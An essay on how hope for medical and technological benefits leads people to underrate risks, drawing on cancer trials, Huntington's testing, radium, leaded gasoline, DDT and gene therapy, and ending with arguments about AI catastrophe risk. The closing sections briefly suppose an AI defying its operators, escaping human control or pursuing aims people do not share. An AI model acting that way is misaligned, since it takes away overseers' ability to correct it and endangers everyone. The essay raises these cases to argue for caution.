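Patients who join phase 1 cancer trials have more reason to hope than they used to. In *Changing the Perception of Early-Phase Cancer Clinical Trials*, Reynolds interviews a researcher at the US National Cancer Institute whose team reviewed two decades of the institute's phase 1 trials. The share of patients whose tumors shrank or disappeared nearly doubled to 18% in the most recent years, while fewer than 1% died from the treatment. But a tumor that shrinks can grow back, and AusDoc reports that only 1.2% of phase 1 participants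 received a drug that the FDA later approved for their disease at the dose they took.

Patients also tend to think they will do better than others in the same trial. Lynn Jansen and colleagues asked 72 people in early-phase trials to compare their chances with those of fellow participants. According to OncLive's *Excessive Optimism Plagues Early Cancer Studies* (2011), about 60% were unrealistically optimistic that the drug would control their cancer, but only 39% were about avoiding a health problem from it.

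Harris and colleagues objected that when people compare their own risk of a rare misfortune with the average, they can look optimistic even if they are all correct. That objection has less force here. In an early cancer trial the benefit is the rare event, so patients who knew their own futures would mostly rate their chances below average and look pessimistic.

One possible cause of the high hopes is the therapeutic misconception, in which people mistake research for ordinary treatment. A doctor adapts treatment to each patient, but a trial may fix the dose and assign drugs at random. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* describes three forms of the mistake, including believing that the trial will tailor treatment to one's own needs and not realizing that the trial's purpose is to gain knowledge.

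The Hastings Center's *Unrealistic Optimism Appears Common in Early Cancer Trials* (2011) reports that 72% of Jansen's patients knew the trial was meant to help future patients and not necessarily them. Those who misunderstood this were not significantly more optimistic than the rest, but the study was small and could easily have missed a link. *Dispositional optimism and therapeutic expectations in early-phase oncology trials* (2016), however, found that unrealistic optimism and this misconception tended to go together. Even a patient who understands that she is in an experiment can overestimate her chances, an error that *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* calls therapeutic misestimation.

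### When a high number expresses hope

Suppose a woman in a phase 1 trial says she has an 80% chance of getting better. She may believe it, but *Patient expectations of benefit from phase I clinical trials* (2003) argues that she may instead be reassuring her family or trying to improve her chances by saying she is optimistic. She may also have heard several forecasts from different people and be repeating the one she likes best.

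In an experiment described in The ASCO Post's *Patient Expectations of Benefit in Early-phase Trials*, Kevin Weinfurt and colleagues tested whether the wording of a question affects how much benefit patients say they expect. They randomly assigned 171 trial patients to different questions. Patients asked how confident they were that the treatment would control their own cancer gave an average answer of 64%, while those asked how many of 100 participants would have their cancer controlled gave an average of 43.

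The wording therefore accounts for about 21 points, probably because patients were voicing hope or thought themselves luckier than others. But 43 in 100 is still well above the historical rate. Among the patients asked this question, those who gave higher numbers tended to know less about research, so some of them may have misunderstood the odds for reasons unrelated to hope.

Interviews suggest that patients join early-stage cancer trials more out of hope than misunderstanding. *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials* (Escritt, Mann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 13 studies with 328 participants. Patients joined mainly because they hoped to benefit, and many felt that they should stay positive and try everything. Escritt and colleagues conclude that patients' accounts more often showed a difference between what they hoped for and what they expected than a poor understanding of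 the trial. Duke Health's *Patients' High Expectations of Benefit in Early Stage Clinical Trials* describes similar patients, who understood the risks but believed that a positive attitude might improve their chances.

### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease gradually destroys a person's control of movement and ability to think, and it has no cure. The child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it, and everyone who inherits the mutation eventually falls ill. Since 1993, people at risk have been able to find out whether they have the mutation by taking a blood test that costs a few hundred dollars.

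Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people at risk of Huntington's disease who had not taken the genetic test when they joined. Only about 7% took it over the next ten years. At regular visits, doctors looked for early signs of the disease and participants estimated their own chance of carrying the genetic change. People with few signs put it at about 40% on average, slightly below the true figure. As the signs worsened and the true chance approached 100%, the average estimate rose to just over 50%. When doctors were at least 99% sure that participants had the disease, 11% of those participants still said there was no chance of it.

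Participants who remained unsure whether they carried the change made plans that matched their optimism. They retired at the same rate as people who knew they did not carry it, and this was largely true even of those with a 90% risk. People who knew they carried the change were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they did not.

Oster and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people enjoy or dread the future in advance, and can believe what they like about it until they are tested. Suppose a healthy life with suitable plans is worth 1, a sick life with suitable plans is worth 0, and planning for the wrong future reduces either value by 0.5. If anticipation doesn't matter, a free test is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to a woman at 50% risk, because it removes a 50% chance of losing 0.5 by planning wrongly.

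If anticipation matters 40% as much as what actually happens, losing a comforting belief would reduce the test's value to her by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, leaving only 0.05. A small fee or a long drive to the clinic could then put her off. In this example, she would keep believing she was healthy, and planning accordingly, until her true risk passed 80%.

The data do not prove that the participants were thinking wishfully. The doctors did not tell them what the examinations had found, so some may not have noticed their own symptoms or known what they meant. The disease itself may also have kept them from recognizing their symptoms. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* (Klinowski and Paulsen, 2013) points out that it damages parts of the brain that people need to recognize their own impairments. Patients can rate other people's abilities accurately while overrating their own. In one study the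 paper cites, half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first, even though they already knew they carried the genetic change.

Brain damage would also explain why people with the most visible signs were the most likely to say they had no chance of carrying the change. The model cannot explain this, because if people chose their beliefs as Oster and colleagues suggest, fewer should say they had no chance as their signs got worse.

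Someone who privately thinks he has the disease might still avoid the test for several reasons, so avoiding it doesn't show that he expects good news. In the study, 60% said that preferring to live with uncertainty was an important reason for not taking the test, while 20% mentioned the cost. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* gives two other reasons, worry about the effect on their children and fear of a bad result.

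### How much risk of death patients will accept

Patients can also see a danger clearly and choose to face it. To measure how much danger they would accept, researchers often use a choice experiment:

1. Patients choose between pairs of imaginary treatments. One might hold off a cancer for three years with no risk of death, and the other for five years with a 5% risk.
2. From many such choices, researchers estimate how much each benefit and each risk counts in patients' decisions.
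3. They divide the value of a benefit by the cost of one percentage point of risk. If two more years are worth 4 units and each point of risk costs half a unit, the maximum acceptable risk is 8%.

The researchers tell patients the probabilities, so patients have little room to lower them out of hope. This method distinguishes willingness to accept a risk from underestimating it much better than asking patients about a real treatment does.

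*Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* applied the method to people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Patients who were willing to trade risk for benefit would accept up to an 8% risk that the treatment killed them in exchange for two more years without a relapse. By the expected-value rule, they treated death from the treatment as 11.5 times as bad as the two years were good (0.92 / 0.08). The other patients mostly chose whichever treatment was least likely to kill them.

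The patients who were willing to trade would also accept up to a 30% risk of hospitalization with severe side effects if the risk of death was zero, but they would not accept both maximum risks at once. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022) warn in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* that figures for one risk at a time can mislead for this reason, and recommend reporting the combinations that patients would accept. If each percentage point of a risk always counts the same, a 4% risk of death with a 15% risk of hospitalization would be just acceptable.

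### Do sicker patients and their families accept more?

Sicker patients sometimes accept more risk. *“Cure” for multiple sclerosis (MS)*, a pilot survey in Poland, asked patients what risk of death they would accept for a cure. Of the more disabled patients, 64.4% would accept a risk of 10% or more, compared with 41.5% of the less disabled. However, the patients defined "cure" for themselves. About half would count relief from their current symptoms as a cure, which would be a larger benefit to someone with severe symptoms.

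The pattern is not reliable across diseases. Multiple system atrophy looks like Parkinson's disease at first but progresses faster and is fatal, and drugs do little for its symptoms. *Risk willingness in multiple system atrophy and Parkinson’s disease understanding patient preferences* hypothesized that these patients would accept more risk than people with Parkinson's, but found no significant difference. People with the same disease varied widely, and many with multiple system atrophy refused to take greater risks despite a very poor quality of life. Having little time left may make some people desperate for more and others unwilling to risk what remains.

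Families can be more hopeful than patients. In *Oncologists' reflections on patient rights and access to compassionate use drugs*, most of the cancer doctors interviewed thought that patients who sought unapproved drugs had realistic expectations, but that relatives' expectations were often unrealistic. That impression may be skewed if the doctors hear more from relatives who are pressing them for a drug.

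Parents often have to decide for a child. Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that weakens boys' muscles and usually kills them as young adults. Holly Peay and colleagues surveyed 119 parents and other caregivers in the United States and found that these caregivers would accept a serious risk to the child for a drug that slowed the muscle weakening, even if it did not cure the disease or lengthen life.

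### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

A whole group of patients can hope for more from a treatment than the evidence supports. In the late 1980s some cancer specialists began treating advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy. These doses destroy the bone marrow, so doctors removed some of a woman's marrow beforehand and returned it afterwards. Early studies, which had no randomly chosen comparison group, suggested that women lived longer with the treatment. But doctors had selected women who were fit enough for it and whose tumors were already shrinking, and these women would have lived longer than average anyway.

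Many insurers refused to pay because the treatment was experimental. Patients and their families sued them, held fundraisers and lobbied politicians, with support from doctors who believed in the treatment and hospitals that earned money from it. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, who had died after her insurer refused to cover a transplant. The next year the federal government told its employees' insurers to cover the treatment, and several states passed similar laws.

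Once insurers paid for transplants, few women wanted to join a randomized trial that might assign them to ordinary chemotherapy, so it took about a decade to learn whether transplants improved survival. Of five trials reported in 1999, four showed no clear gain in survival. The fifth, from South Africa, reported a large benefit, but investigators found the next year that its results were fraudulent. In an American trial of women whose cancer had spread, 32% of those assigned to a transplant were alive after three years, compared with 38% of those assigned to ordinary chemotherapy, a difference that could be due to chance.

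By then between 23,000 and 40,000 American women had received the treatment, which typically cost $80,000 or more. Some died from it, and many others spent weeks of their short remaining lives in the hospital.

These women knew the treatment was dangerous, and their doctors told them so. Because their disease was otherwise fatal, they could reasonably accept a high risk of dying from a treatment that worked. But they, like many specialists, overestimated this treatment's benefit.

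### How AIDS activists changed drug approval

AIDS patients made similar demands in the same years, and their campaign helped save many lives. In the late 1980s an AIDS diagnosis usually meant death within a few years, while the FDA often took years to approve a drug. In October 1988 more than a thousand members and supporters of the protest group ACT UP surrounded the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs.

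The FDA and the government's AIDS researchers gave way on several points. They let patients who could not join a trial take promising drugs while the trials continued, and more than 20,000 people received the drug ddI this way before its approval in 1991. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease on early signs of benefit, such as a rise in immune cell counts, but requires the company to confirm the benefit afterwards. In 1996 the FDA approved the HIV drug indinavir in 42 days. Drug combinations that included indinavir or similar drugs turned HIV into a treatable infection, and the US death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997.

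Faster approval was only part of the reason, since scientists first had to find drugs that worked. Speed also had drawbacks. Many people without symptoms took AZT, the first HIV drug, until a large trial found in 1993 that starting it early did not help them live longer. Some activists then changed their position. In 1994 members of the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the FDA to require a larger trial before approving the next class of drugs.

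The breast cancer patients and the AIDS activists were equally desperate, so the strength of their hope cannot explain why the outcomes differed. The AIDS drugs worked better, and doctors could tell sooner whether a drug was working because blood tests showed its effect within weeks. Many AIDS activists also learned the science, joined the committees that planned trials and helped recruit patients, whereas the campaign for bone marrow transplants drew patients away from the trials that could have shown whether the treatment worked.

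Right-to-try laws go further than the AIDS reforms. Since 2018, federal law has let some Americans with life-threatening diseases ask companies for unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission. The patients must have no approved options left and be unable to join a trial, and the drug must have passed phase 1. The law is named after three people with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Few patients have used it, partly because companies may refuse, and the FDA was already granting about 99% of requests for unapproved drugs.

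People with ALS also pressed the FDA to approve Relyvrio, and the agency did so in 2022, based on a trial with 137 participants. A trial about five times as large later found no benefit, and the company withdrew the drug in 2024. Patients had lost money and some hope, but the larger trial corrected the mistake within two years.

### From patients to AI

The patients in these studies overestimated benefits more clearly than they underestimated dangers. If people who hope for a cure from AI do the same, they could give an accurate probability of catastrophe and still accept too much risk. Suppose a sick man thinks a cure would be as good for him as a catastrophe would be bad. If he believes AI has a 50% chance of curing him in time, provided there is no catastrophe, he can accept a risk of up to 33% under the expected-value rule (0.5 / 1.5). If the true chance of a cure is 10%, the limit is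 only 9% (0.1 / 1.1). The removed-benefit test would not reveal this error, because his estimate of the danger would stay the same when he no longer needed AI.

Doctors compared women who had bone marrow transplants for breast cancer with women who did not, and found that the transplants did not work. Nobody can run a similar comparison to learn whether humanity would survive superintelligence, because there is only one world. Some claims about AI can be tested fairly, such as whether a drug it designed works, but people may learn how dangerous superintelligence is only after someone has built it.

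The figures for acceptable risk also come from people deciding about their own treatment or that of a child in their care. A trial participant signs a consent form and can usually leave. When AIDS activists demanded unproven drugs, the people who took those drugs bore most of the risk. The 70-year-old with heart disease may choose an operation with an 8% risk of death, but if he wants companies to take the same risk with AI, his daughter will face it too, whether or not she agrees.

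## When have promised benefits hidden a technology's hazards?

Over the past century, hopes for several new technologies helped delay action on their dangers, usually together with commercial interests and weak testing. In most cases, someone had warned of the dangers early. These technologies are easier to judge than AI because people now know how serious the hazards were.

### Radium as a medicine

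In 1925 William Bailey, an American businessman who falsely called himself a doctor, began selling Radithor, a tonic of distilled water and radium that he guaranteed was harmless. Each half-ounce bottle cost $1 and held at least 1 microcurie (a unit of radioactivity) each of two forms of radium. ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)* puts sales at more than 400,000 bottles, with a profit margin of about 400%.

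Eben Byers, who ran a steel company, started drinking Radithor, a radium drink, in December 1927 because a doctor recommended it for an injured arm. He felt so much better that he drank about three bottles a day for two years and sent cases of it to friends. Then his teeth fell out, and surgeons removed most of his jaw. He died in 1932, aged 51. Time's *Radium Drinks* reported that a close friend of Byers had died of radium poisoning the previous autumn.

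Doctors already knew that radium could burn the skin, but they were slower to see the danger of swallowing it. Coursey (2022), in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*, notes that the American Medical Association approved radium solutions for internal use in 1914 and did not withdraw its approval until 1932. Yet doctors had linked radium to disease by 1925, in young women who painted luminous watch dials and shaped their brushes with their lips. Byers took his first bottle of radium solution in 1927. According to HistoryNet, the man who eventually diagnosed him had examined one of the dial painters in 1925 on behalf of her employer.

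Some of radium's promoters took it themselves, so they probably believed in it. An Argonne National Laboratory review of American radium studies describes C. Everett Field, a physician who gave about 6,000 radium injections in 12 years. After Field died at 81, researchers calculated that he had absorbed about 92 microcuries of radium. Byers's doctor said that he himself had drunk as much radium water as Byers and was healthy at 51.

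A person's good health was weak evidence that radium was safe, because most of the 2,403 people in Argonne's files suffered no recognizable harm, and cancers could take from 5 to more than 50 years to appear. In women, the risk of bone cancer rose with roughly the square or the cube of the dose. About a fifth of swallowed radium enters the blood, so Byers, who drank some 2,200 bottles, absorbed about 440 microcuries of each form of radium in them. Counting only one form, that is nearly five times Field's dose. If the square rule held for men, Byers's risk of bone cancer was more than 20 times Field's.

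Ignorance explains much of the delay in acting on radium's dangers before 1925. After that, hope kept some doctors and patients using radium, and William Bailey, who sold the radium drink Radithor, had a large income to protect. In December 1931 the Federal Trade Commission ordered him to stop calling Radithor harmless.

### Leaded gasoline

General Motors put lead into gasoline although its chemists knew lead was a poison. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021) dates the first engine test of the additive, tetraethyl lead, to December 1921. Tetraethyl lead prevented knocking, in which fuel ignites too early, and so allowed more powerful engines.

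A chemist warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect in busy streets, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards*. When the service asked General Motors about this, the company's chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, replied that the average street would probably be free of lead, but admitted that nobody had done any experiments. In 1921 Midgley had driven a car on gasoline mixed with 30% alcohol and praised the results, but once the company had invested in lead, he denied that any alternative to it existed.

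In October 1924, workers at a New Jersey plant that made the lead additive for gasoline began to hallucinate, and five died within days. Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, puts the total number of refinery workers killed at 17 or more. The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, where an industry executive called the additive an apparent "gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public noticed.

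Emery Hayhurst, a scientist at the conference, said that leaded gasoline was safe because two years of public use had produced no known poisonings. In a private letter a week earlier, he had agreed with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but added that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". He seems to accept the risk in the letter, while his public statement encouraged others to think the risk was smaller. He was also a paid consultant to the company that sold the additive, so his income and his belief in progress both gave him reason to defend it. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, conclude that officials and scientists came under pressure to minimize the hazard in order to protect the car and oil industries.

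After the conference, a government committee spent seven months studying 252 people, including drivers and garage workers. It found no good reason for a ban but warned that longer exposure might cause harm, and it urged the Public Health Service to continue the research. The service never did, and for the next 40 years the industry funded all the studies of the additive.

The United States began to phase out leaded gasoline in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution rules. Researchers had also begun to find that small amounts of lead lowered children's intelligence. In the late 1970s, 77.8% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, a level that later became the official threshold for concern. By the early 1990s, 4.4% did. Profit explains the delay in removing lead better than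 hope does, although the promise of progress gave people without a financial stake a reason to accept leaded gasoline.

### DDT

The insecticide DDT delivered much of what its supporters promised. Paul Müller, a Swiss chemist, discovered in 1939 that it killed insects. During a typhus epidemic in Naples in the winter of 1943–44, health workers treated 1.3 million people with DDT in three weeks and brought the disease under control. The insecticide then became the main weapon in a worldwide campaign against malaria.

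The European Environment Agency notes that the speech presenting Müller's 1948 Nobel Prize treated DDT's very slow breakdown as a practical advantage. This persistence later became one of the main environmental objections to DDT, which built up in birds of prey and thinned their eggshells. People who admired what DDT had done against typhus saw the property that made it dangerous as an advantage, much as the affect heuristic predicts.

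American government biologists found in the mid-1940s that heavy DDT spraying killed birds and fish. But chemists could not readily measure traces of it in wild animals until better instruments arrived in the 1950s, so honest ignorance explains more of the delay in acting on DDT than of the delay in acting on lead. Rachel Carson brought the problem to the public in her 1962 book *Silent Spring*, and chemical companies attacked her for it. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972.

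Fear of DDT also did harm. South Africa stopped using it against malaria in 1996, and a mosquito that could survive the replacement insecticides spread back into the country. After serious outbreaks, the government started spraying DDT inside houses again. Indoor spraying releases much less DDT into the environment than spraying crops does, and an international treaty on persistent pollutants still allows it.

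### Nuclear energy in the 1950s

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the same speech he expected them to know famine only from history and to live much longer, because scientists would defeat diseases and learn what causes aging. AI company leaders now make very similar promises.

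Strauss's commission acknowledged the danger in 1957, when it published an estimate that the worst accident at a reactor near a large city could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage, though it judged such an accident very unlikely. Private insurers would not cover a loss of that size, so Congress limited the industry's liability to $560 million the same year to get companies to build reactors anyway. The commission and Congress accepted the risk, but people living near the reactors would bear much of it.

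Enthusiasm for nuclear power seems to have hidden its cost more than its danger. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl reactor killed about 30 people within months, and a United Nations-backed study estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. But nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity. Strauss's promise failed mainly on price. The European Environment Agency notes that the cost of nuclear electricity quadrupled in the 1980s, and that American utilities had begun canceling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

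The commission's judgment was worse when it tried to use nuclear bombs for construction in Project Plowshare, a program begun in 1957. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to use hydrogen bombs to blast a harbor out of the Alaskan coast near the Inupiat village of Point Hope. Villagers objected, and biologists working for the commission warned that fallout would pass from lichen to caribou and then to the people who ate the caribou. The commission shelved the plan in 1962. That July, it exploded a 104-kiloton bomb under the Nevada desert to test excavation. The blast left a crater about 390 meters wide and spread fallout over several states.

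Later explosions released natural gas from rock, but the gas was too radioactive to sell. The program ended in 1977 after 27 tests, without completing any useful project. Commercial profit was only a minor motive for the program. The scientists hoped to turn weapons to good use, and Strauss also hoped peaceful explosions would make the public more willing to accept weapons tests.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

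Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. Diet and drugs controlled his mild form of a liver disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Doctors infused his liver with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene, and a severe immune reaction killed him four days later. The trial tested safety and could not have cured him. He had volunteered to help babies with the fatal form of the disease.

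FDA investigators found that his ammonia level had been above the trial's limit shortly before treatment. They also found that the team had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and that the consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after high doses of a similar virus. Before the trial began, a reviewer on a federal advisory committee had argued that the treatment was too dangerous to test on people who were fairly well.

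James Wilson, who directed the institute behind the trial, had founded a company that paid for part of the institute's research and held rights to its discoveries. Because of this financial interest, the university barred him from enrolling or treating patients. When another firm bought the company in 2000, his shares were worth about $13.5 million. Wilson has since said that the simplicity of replacing a broken gene with a working one attracted researchers.

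Nobody has shown that money caused the errors. An investigator with no shares might have made the same ones out of eagerness to cure dying babies. Researchers later moved to other viruses and more careful dosing, and in 2017 the FDA approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease.

### When fear delayed a benefit

In 2000 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced golden rice, a rice they had genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Environmental groups campaigned against the rice, and in 2013 protesters destroyed a trial field in the Philippines. The Philippine government allowed farmers to grow it in 2021. A court withdrew the permission in 2024, although food safety agencies in several countries had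 found the rice safe to eat.

Fear explains only part of the delay in getting Golden Rice to farmers. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and researchers didn't produce one with up to 23 times as much until 2005. Breeders then found that some of the new plants gave poor harvests. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone over about a decade. That figure depends on how soon a good version could have reached farmers without the opposition.

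Caution about new drugs has had mixed results. From 1965, British doctors could prescribe the heart drug propranolol for angina, a type of chest pain, but the FDA did not approve it for this use until 1973. Some American patients must have suffered or died in the meantime. Practolol, a related drug that the FDA never approved, went on sale in Britain in 1970. It damaged some patients' eyes so badly that its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later.

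Fear can also lead people to act too quickly. In 1976 the US government decided to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak at an army base. The epidemic never came, but some 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the program because of reports of a rare nerve disease. By then the reports included 107 cases and six deaths.

### How often are warnings wrong?

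The best-known collection of ignored warnings comes from the European Environment Agency. Its first volume, published in 2001, examined 14 hazards, including asbestos and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. In every case, authorities had failed to act on early warnings. Critics objected that the agency had picked cases in which the warnings proved right, so the collection could not show how often warnings are right. The agency acknowledged this gap in its second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), and added a study of false alarms.

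Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner studied 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence showed with high confidence that the danger did not exist.

| What Hansen and Tickner concluded | Cases |
|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unclear | 32 |
| No government had acted on the warning | 11 |
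| Critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 |
| Reducing one risk had created or could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, a disease of corn, and the use of radiation to kill germs in food. The European Environment Agency overstates the case when it concludes that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Hansen and Tickner left out the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no government restricted the vaccine, although frightened parents in Britain stopped vaccinating their children. They placed nuclear power among the cases where critics had considered only part of the danger, partly because it was expensive, but high costs do not make a fear of accidents more accurate. Some of the 32 unclear cases may also prove harmless.

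A different sample gave a much higher rate of false alarms. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. He judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13, or 42%, were not. Warnings based on normal research at a recognized scientific institution were right more often than those from government officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was valid.

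Both counts also miss some of the harm caused by fear. If a company abandons a useful drug because it expects regulators to reject it, the patients who would have benefited never find out, so they are harder to count than people poisoned by a bad drug.

### What the cases have in common

When promised benefits delayed action on a hazard, the people who hoped for those benefits usually worked with, or depended on, others who stood to gain money or influence. Weak testing let both groups keep believing what suited them, as happened with bone marrow transplants for breast cancer. Hope alone seldom kept a hazard hidden for long once someone had measured it well.

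| Technology | Early warning | Main action | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radium drinks | 1925 | 1931 order against Radithor's maker | Customers were dying |
| Leaded gasoline | 1922 | 1973 rule to reduce lead in US gasoline | Two generations had breathed lead |
| DDT | Mid-1940s | 1972 US ban on most uses | Birds of prey had declined in many countries |
| Gene therapy at Pennsylvania | Before the trial began | FDA halted the institute's trials in January 2000 | One volunteer had died |

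These cases do not show how often hope misleads people, because historians remember them for going wrong. Anesthetics and antibiotics also aroused great hopes, and both were worth the risk. We also cannot know how likely Hayhurst would have thought mass lead poisoning was if he had expected no benefit from leaded fuel.

### Why correction matters

People corrected these mistakes only after the harm had begun. That works when damage builds up slowly and leaves enough people to study it and change course. Average blood lead levels in the United States fell by more than 90% as the country phased out leaded gasoline. Governments could correct many harms from AI in the same way, such as fraud or bad medical advice. But if a superintelligence escaped human control and killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

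The history of technology is a poor guide to how likely a new technology is to destroy humanity. Anyone who studies that history lives in a world where no invention has yet done so, whether past risks were tiny or people were lucky. If a civilization develops 20 technologies, each with an independent 1% chance of destroying it, it has about an 82% chance of surviving them all (0.99^20). If it survives, its historians could say that every hazard so far had been correctable.

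Smaller warnings may come before an AI catastrophe, such as a system that defies its operators but does only limited damage. People could then correct course in time if they acted on the warnings. General Motors heard about the danger of lead in 1922, before it had sold any leaded gasoline, and went on to sell it anyway.

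## Is it consistent to expect AI to cure aging and to expect it to be safe?

It is consistent to expect AI to cure aging and to expect it to be safe. Anyone who is confident of the cure must also be confident that no catastrophe will kill everyone first, since that would prevent the cure. Less severe harms can occur alongside benefits. DDT stopped a typhus epidemic and also harmed birds, so someone in 1944 could sensibly have expected both. But hope for a cure is not a reason to believe that no catastrophe will kill everyone first.

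### Why the two chances cannot exceed 100%

Suppose the 70-year-old man with heart disease thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will produce cures for aging and most diseases by 2040. If a catastrophe killed everyone before then, there would be no cures, so he can give at most a 20% chance to a catastrophe that prevents them. If he says 30%, his two estimates add up to 110%, which is inconsistent whatever the evidence about AI.

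He must put the chance of a catastrophe below 20%, because he could also miss out on cures for more ordinary reasons. AI progress may slow down, aging may prove too complicated, or trials may last until 2045. If he thinks there is a 15% chance that something like this happens, only 5% remains for a catastrophe.

The rule applies only to a catastrophe that would prevent the cures. If cures arrived in 2035 and a catastrophe followed in 2038, both would have happened by 2040. Some existential catastrophes would leave people alive, and an AI that took permanent control of the world might still cure the people it ruled, though few people who hope for a cure imagine this outcome.

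An 80% chance of cures and a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent them add up to more than 100%, so someone who believes both has to lower at least one. The arithmetic doesn't show which estimate is wrong, and someone who badly wants a cure has a motive to lower the estimate of catastrophe.

### The step that hope can leave out

A cure that depends on very capable AI requires three things. Someone has to build the AI, it must not lead to a catastrophe first, and the biological research has to succeed, including the slow work of testing treatments in people. The chance of a cure is therefore

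*P*(cure) = *P*(capable AI) × *P*(no catastrophe, given capable AI) × *P*(success in biology, given both)

Suppose the man puts the chance of capable AI by 2040 at 90% and the chance of success in biology at 90%, which is generous. He multiplies them to get 81% and tells his daughter that the chance of a cure is about 80%. He has left out the chance that AI is safe, which has the same effect as setting it to 100%, though he would probably say no if she asked whether AI was certain to be safe.

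| Chance of no catastrophe, given capable AI | Chance of a cure | Chance of a catastrophe first |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, or left out | 81% | 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 65% | 18% |
| 50% | 40.5% | 45% |

To keep his 80%, he would have to believe that very capable AI has about a 99% chance of being safe (0.8 / 0.81).

People can overlook the assumption that AI will be safe when they repeat someone else's forecast. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes what AI could do for medicine if things go well, so his forecast assumes AI is safe. A reader who repeats it as an unconditional prediction has assumed that things will go well.

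### Why AI that could cure aging could also do harm

There is also an argument that the two expectations conflict more deeply. Aging affects nearly every part of the body, so an AI that cured it would probably have to understand how genes, cells and the immune system work together, design molecules or altered viruses to change them, and plan experiments over years. A terrorist with access to those abilities could use them to make a weapon, and so could the AI if it had aims that people did not share.

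Work on medicines already overlaps with work on poisons and diseases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone who wanted to develop a biological weapon.

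*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's reply to a critic. Amodei writes that Anthropic saw concerning results in "uplift" trials, which measure how much AI improves people's ability to do dangerous work, and that it blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

The ability to do harm may also arrive before the cure. Unlike a weapon, a treatment for aging has to be safe and go through years of trials. AI that good at biology would also help people defend themselves, for example by designing vaccines faster. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to billions.

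An AI that could cause a catastrophe won't necessarily cause one. Surgeons have the skill to kill their patients and almost never do so on purpose. The argument therefore doesn't show that cures and safety are incompatible. But someone who expects AI to cure aging can't also be calm for the common reason that AI will never be powerful enough to be very dangerous.

### Could specialized tools cure aging?

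The argument would fail if a narrow AI could cure aging. The usual example of a narrow AI is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It doesn't make plans, so it can't try to seize power. *Keep the Future Human* argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence with generality and autonomy, and that people could get most of the benefits of AI without that combination.

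Readers of the LessWrong essay about the mother who died of meningitis disagreed about whether medicine needs general AI. One thought it needed specialized systems like AlphaFold, not a general agent that could also book flights. A researcher on aging replied that without AGI, the chance of anyone now alive reaching 200 was about zero. Another reader guessed that people would need general AI to work out which questions to ask and which specialized tools to build. The first reader answered that an AI only as intelligent as a person wouldn't be much better at this than people are, and that a superintelligence might do better but would be more dangerous.

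That answer underrates human-level AI, because a company could run millions of copies at high speed. But the aging researcher was giving a personal judgment, and 200 is a very high target. The man with heart disease needs much less, and Wood's foundation is betting that existing AI and biotechnology can provide it.

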